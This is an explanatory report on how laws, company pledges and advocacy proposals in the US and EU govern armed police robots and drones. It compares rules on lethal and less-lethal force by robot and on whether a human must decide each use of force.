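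An older EU directive on police data, from 2016, is broader. It forbids decisions that seriously affect a person and rest solely on automated processing, unless national law allows them with safeguards, including at least the right to have a human intervene. The drafters had databases in mind, though a lawyer could argue that a robot's choice to fire is such a decision. Even then, human review after a shooting would come too late to protect the person shot. For now, limits on force by robots in Europe come mainly from each country's police law and the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applied to the Gibraltar shootings.

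### The robot makers' pledge

In October 2022 six robot makers, including Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics and China's Unitree, signed an open letter. They promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or help others do so, and to review customers' plans when possible.

The pledge covers agile, general-purpose machines such as robot dogs, but not the heavy bomb robots that police already own and have used to kill. The signatories said they did not object to existing technologies that governments use to defend themselves and "uphold their laws", which could describe much police equipment. No outsider can enforce the pledge, and Ghost Robotics, which makes armed robot dogs, did not sign.

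Companies can also change their minds. Skydio, one of the main suppliers of American police drones, had led people to believe that it would stop the military from arming its aircraft. In June 2026 EFF drew attention to a podcast in which Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, called that sort of restriction "ultimately misguided". EFF concluded that Skydio would not restrict its customers' use of its drones at all, although Bry was talking about the military. But EFF is right that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on the sellers' commitments than on any law.

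Boston Dynamics seems to have reached the same conclusion about voluntary promises. It campaigned for the Massachusetts ban alongside the state's ACLU chapter, Governing reports, and testified for it in July 2025 with two industry groups. The company also has a commercial interest in the ban, because a rival's armed robot dog could make people afraid of Boston Dynamics' robot dogs.

### Whether police should have a last resort

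Police who want to keep the option of lethal force by robot say they would rarely use it. San Francisco's police chief, William Scott, called it a last resort for a time when mass violence was becoming more common. Supporters argue that in a case like Dallas, a ban would force a commander to either send officers into gunfire or leave the gunman free to shoot.

The ACLU and EFF want armed police robots banned outright. The ACLU of San Diego argues that the option will keep tempting police, even if departments and manufacturers repeatedly deny any interest. EFF worries that police will gradually widen the use of equipment they got for emergencies. In its campaign against the San Francisco policy, it cited the use of military-grade Predator drones over protests.

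American police shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year, but they are known to have killed someone with a robot only once, in Dallas. Supporters of a ban can therefore argue that it would lead to few deaths, if any, and police can reply that an option used so rarely has done little harm. The disagreement is about whether such killings would stay rare if a written exception allowed them. The spread of Tasers in Britain suggests that they might not.

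A ban on the tactic could also deal fairly with the extreme case, because an officer who broke the rule to save lives could explain the decision afterwards to a prosecutor or a jury, as the Dallas officers in effect did. Supporters of an exception can fairly object that officers should not have to risk prison to rescue hostages, and the mandatory 18 months in the Massachusetts bill would make that risk severe. But if an exception is written in advance, every commander will know that the tactic is available, and some will use it sooner than they should.

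Newsom's argument is stronger because it concerns less-lethal force. If a robot is not allowed to carry tear gas to a window, an officer may have to, and he might shoot someone on the way. Policing Project's *Force* acknowledges that robots with less-lethal weapons could save lives, but still proposes a moratorium on all use of force by robots. It argues that police oversight is weak and the law often shields officers from liability, so nobody could be confident of correcting abuses. It also argues that researchers know too little about how armed robots affect the people who face them.

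The Policing Project also argues that, without rules, one badly judged use of an armed robot could lead to a public backlash in which police lose their unarmed rescue robots as well. During the moratorium, a task force would set standards for accuracy and safety and consider removing officers' immunity for reckless or negligent injuries. But the moratorium could last indefinitely if nobody set up the task force or acted on its findings. A deadline for the task force's report would help.

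Unlike most others, the proposal would also bar police robots from deliberately touching people without consent or blocking their way, except in rescues or to keep people away from hazards. This goes beyond New York's policy and would probably have stopped the police from cornering the man in Hyannis, though cornering him arguably helped to end that standoff without a shooting. Banning a robot from standing in a doorway seems too strict when the alternative is an armed officer.

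EFF also calls for a ban on buying armed drones and robots. A purchase ban is easy to enforce because auditors can check order records at any time, whereas officers have to apply a rule on use during an emergency. But a purchase ban would not have prevented the Dallas killing, because police there already had the robot and the explosives. A city that wants no armed robots needs both a purchase ban and a rule on use.

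### Which rules would catch a robot that acts alone

A complete ban on arming robots also rules out autonomous weapons, even if its drafters never considered them. Rules that allow some force leave a gap, because hardly any of them requires a person to decide whether to use it. The table shows what each rule covers.

| Rule | What it forbids | What it still allows | Would it stop force without a human decision? |
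|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ban, 2022 | Killing with a robot | Less-lethal force | Only lethal force |
| North Dakota law, 2015 | Lethal weapons on police drones | Less-lethal weapons on drones | Only lethal force by drone |
| Illinois law, 2023 | Any weapon on a police drone | Armed ground robots | Yes, for armed drones |
| NYPD policy, 2026 | Weapons and deliberate harm | Nothing, but the department can rewrite it | Yes, for the robots it covers |
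| Massachusetts H.5444 (not passed) | Weapons on any robot, and restraint by robot | Bomb disposal, and destroying property in an emergency | Mostly, but not within the exceptions |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | No force as such | Whatever national law allows | Only if it rests solely on a live face match |
| Policing Project proposal | All force and threats by robot | Bomb disposal and rescue | Yes |
| EFF proposal | All armed police robots and drones | Unarmed robots | Yes, explicitly |

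The Massachusetts bill covers machines that act for themselves, because it defines a robot to include a device that moves on command "or in response to sensor data". The proposed New York State law would also include both remote-controlled and AI-powered machines, according to *New York law to ban civilians from weaponizing robots*. But under the Massachusetts exception, police could lawfully send in a robot that decided by itself when to blow open a wall, and their quarterly reports would not have to mention whether a person had set off the charge.

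New York's police department says only that trained staff operate the robots manually, under its policy's heading on autonomous operation. That describes current practice but doesn't forbid officers to use software that searches a building by itself. San Francisco's short-lived approval in 2022 also assumed a human driver. The police statement described the robots as remote-controlled and named the officials who could authorise deadly force, but it did not require a person to trigger the charge. In 2021, EFF had already called for a ban on armed police robots "whether automated or remotely-controlled".

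North Dakota's 2015 law has the widest gap. It does not prohibit a police drone from finding people and spraying them with pepper gel without human approval. A state that wants to let police use some force by robot could close the gap with a short clause requiring that an officer order each use of force against a particular person and be able to stop it. Courts would still have to decide what counts as an order when a pilot locks a drone onto a man and the link then fails.
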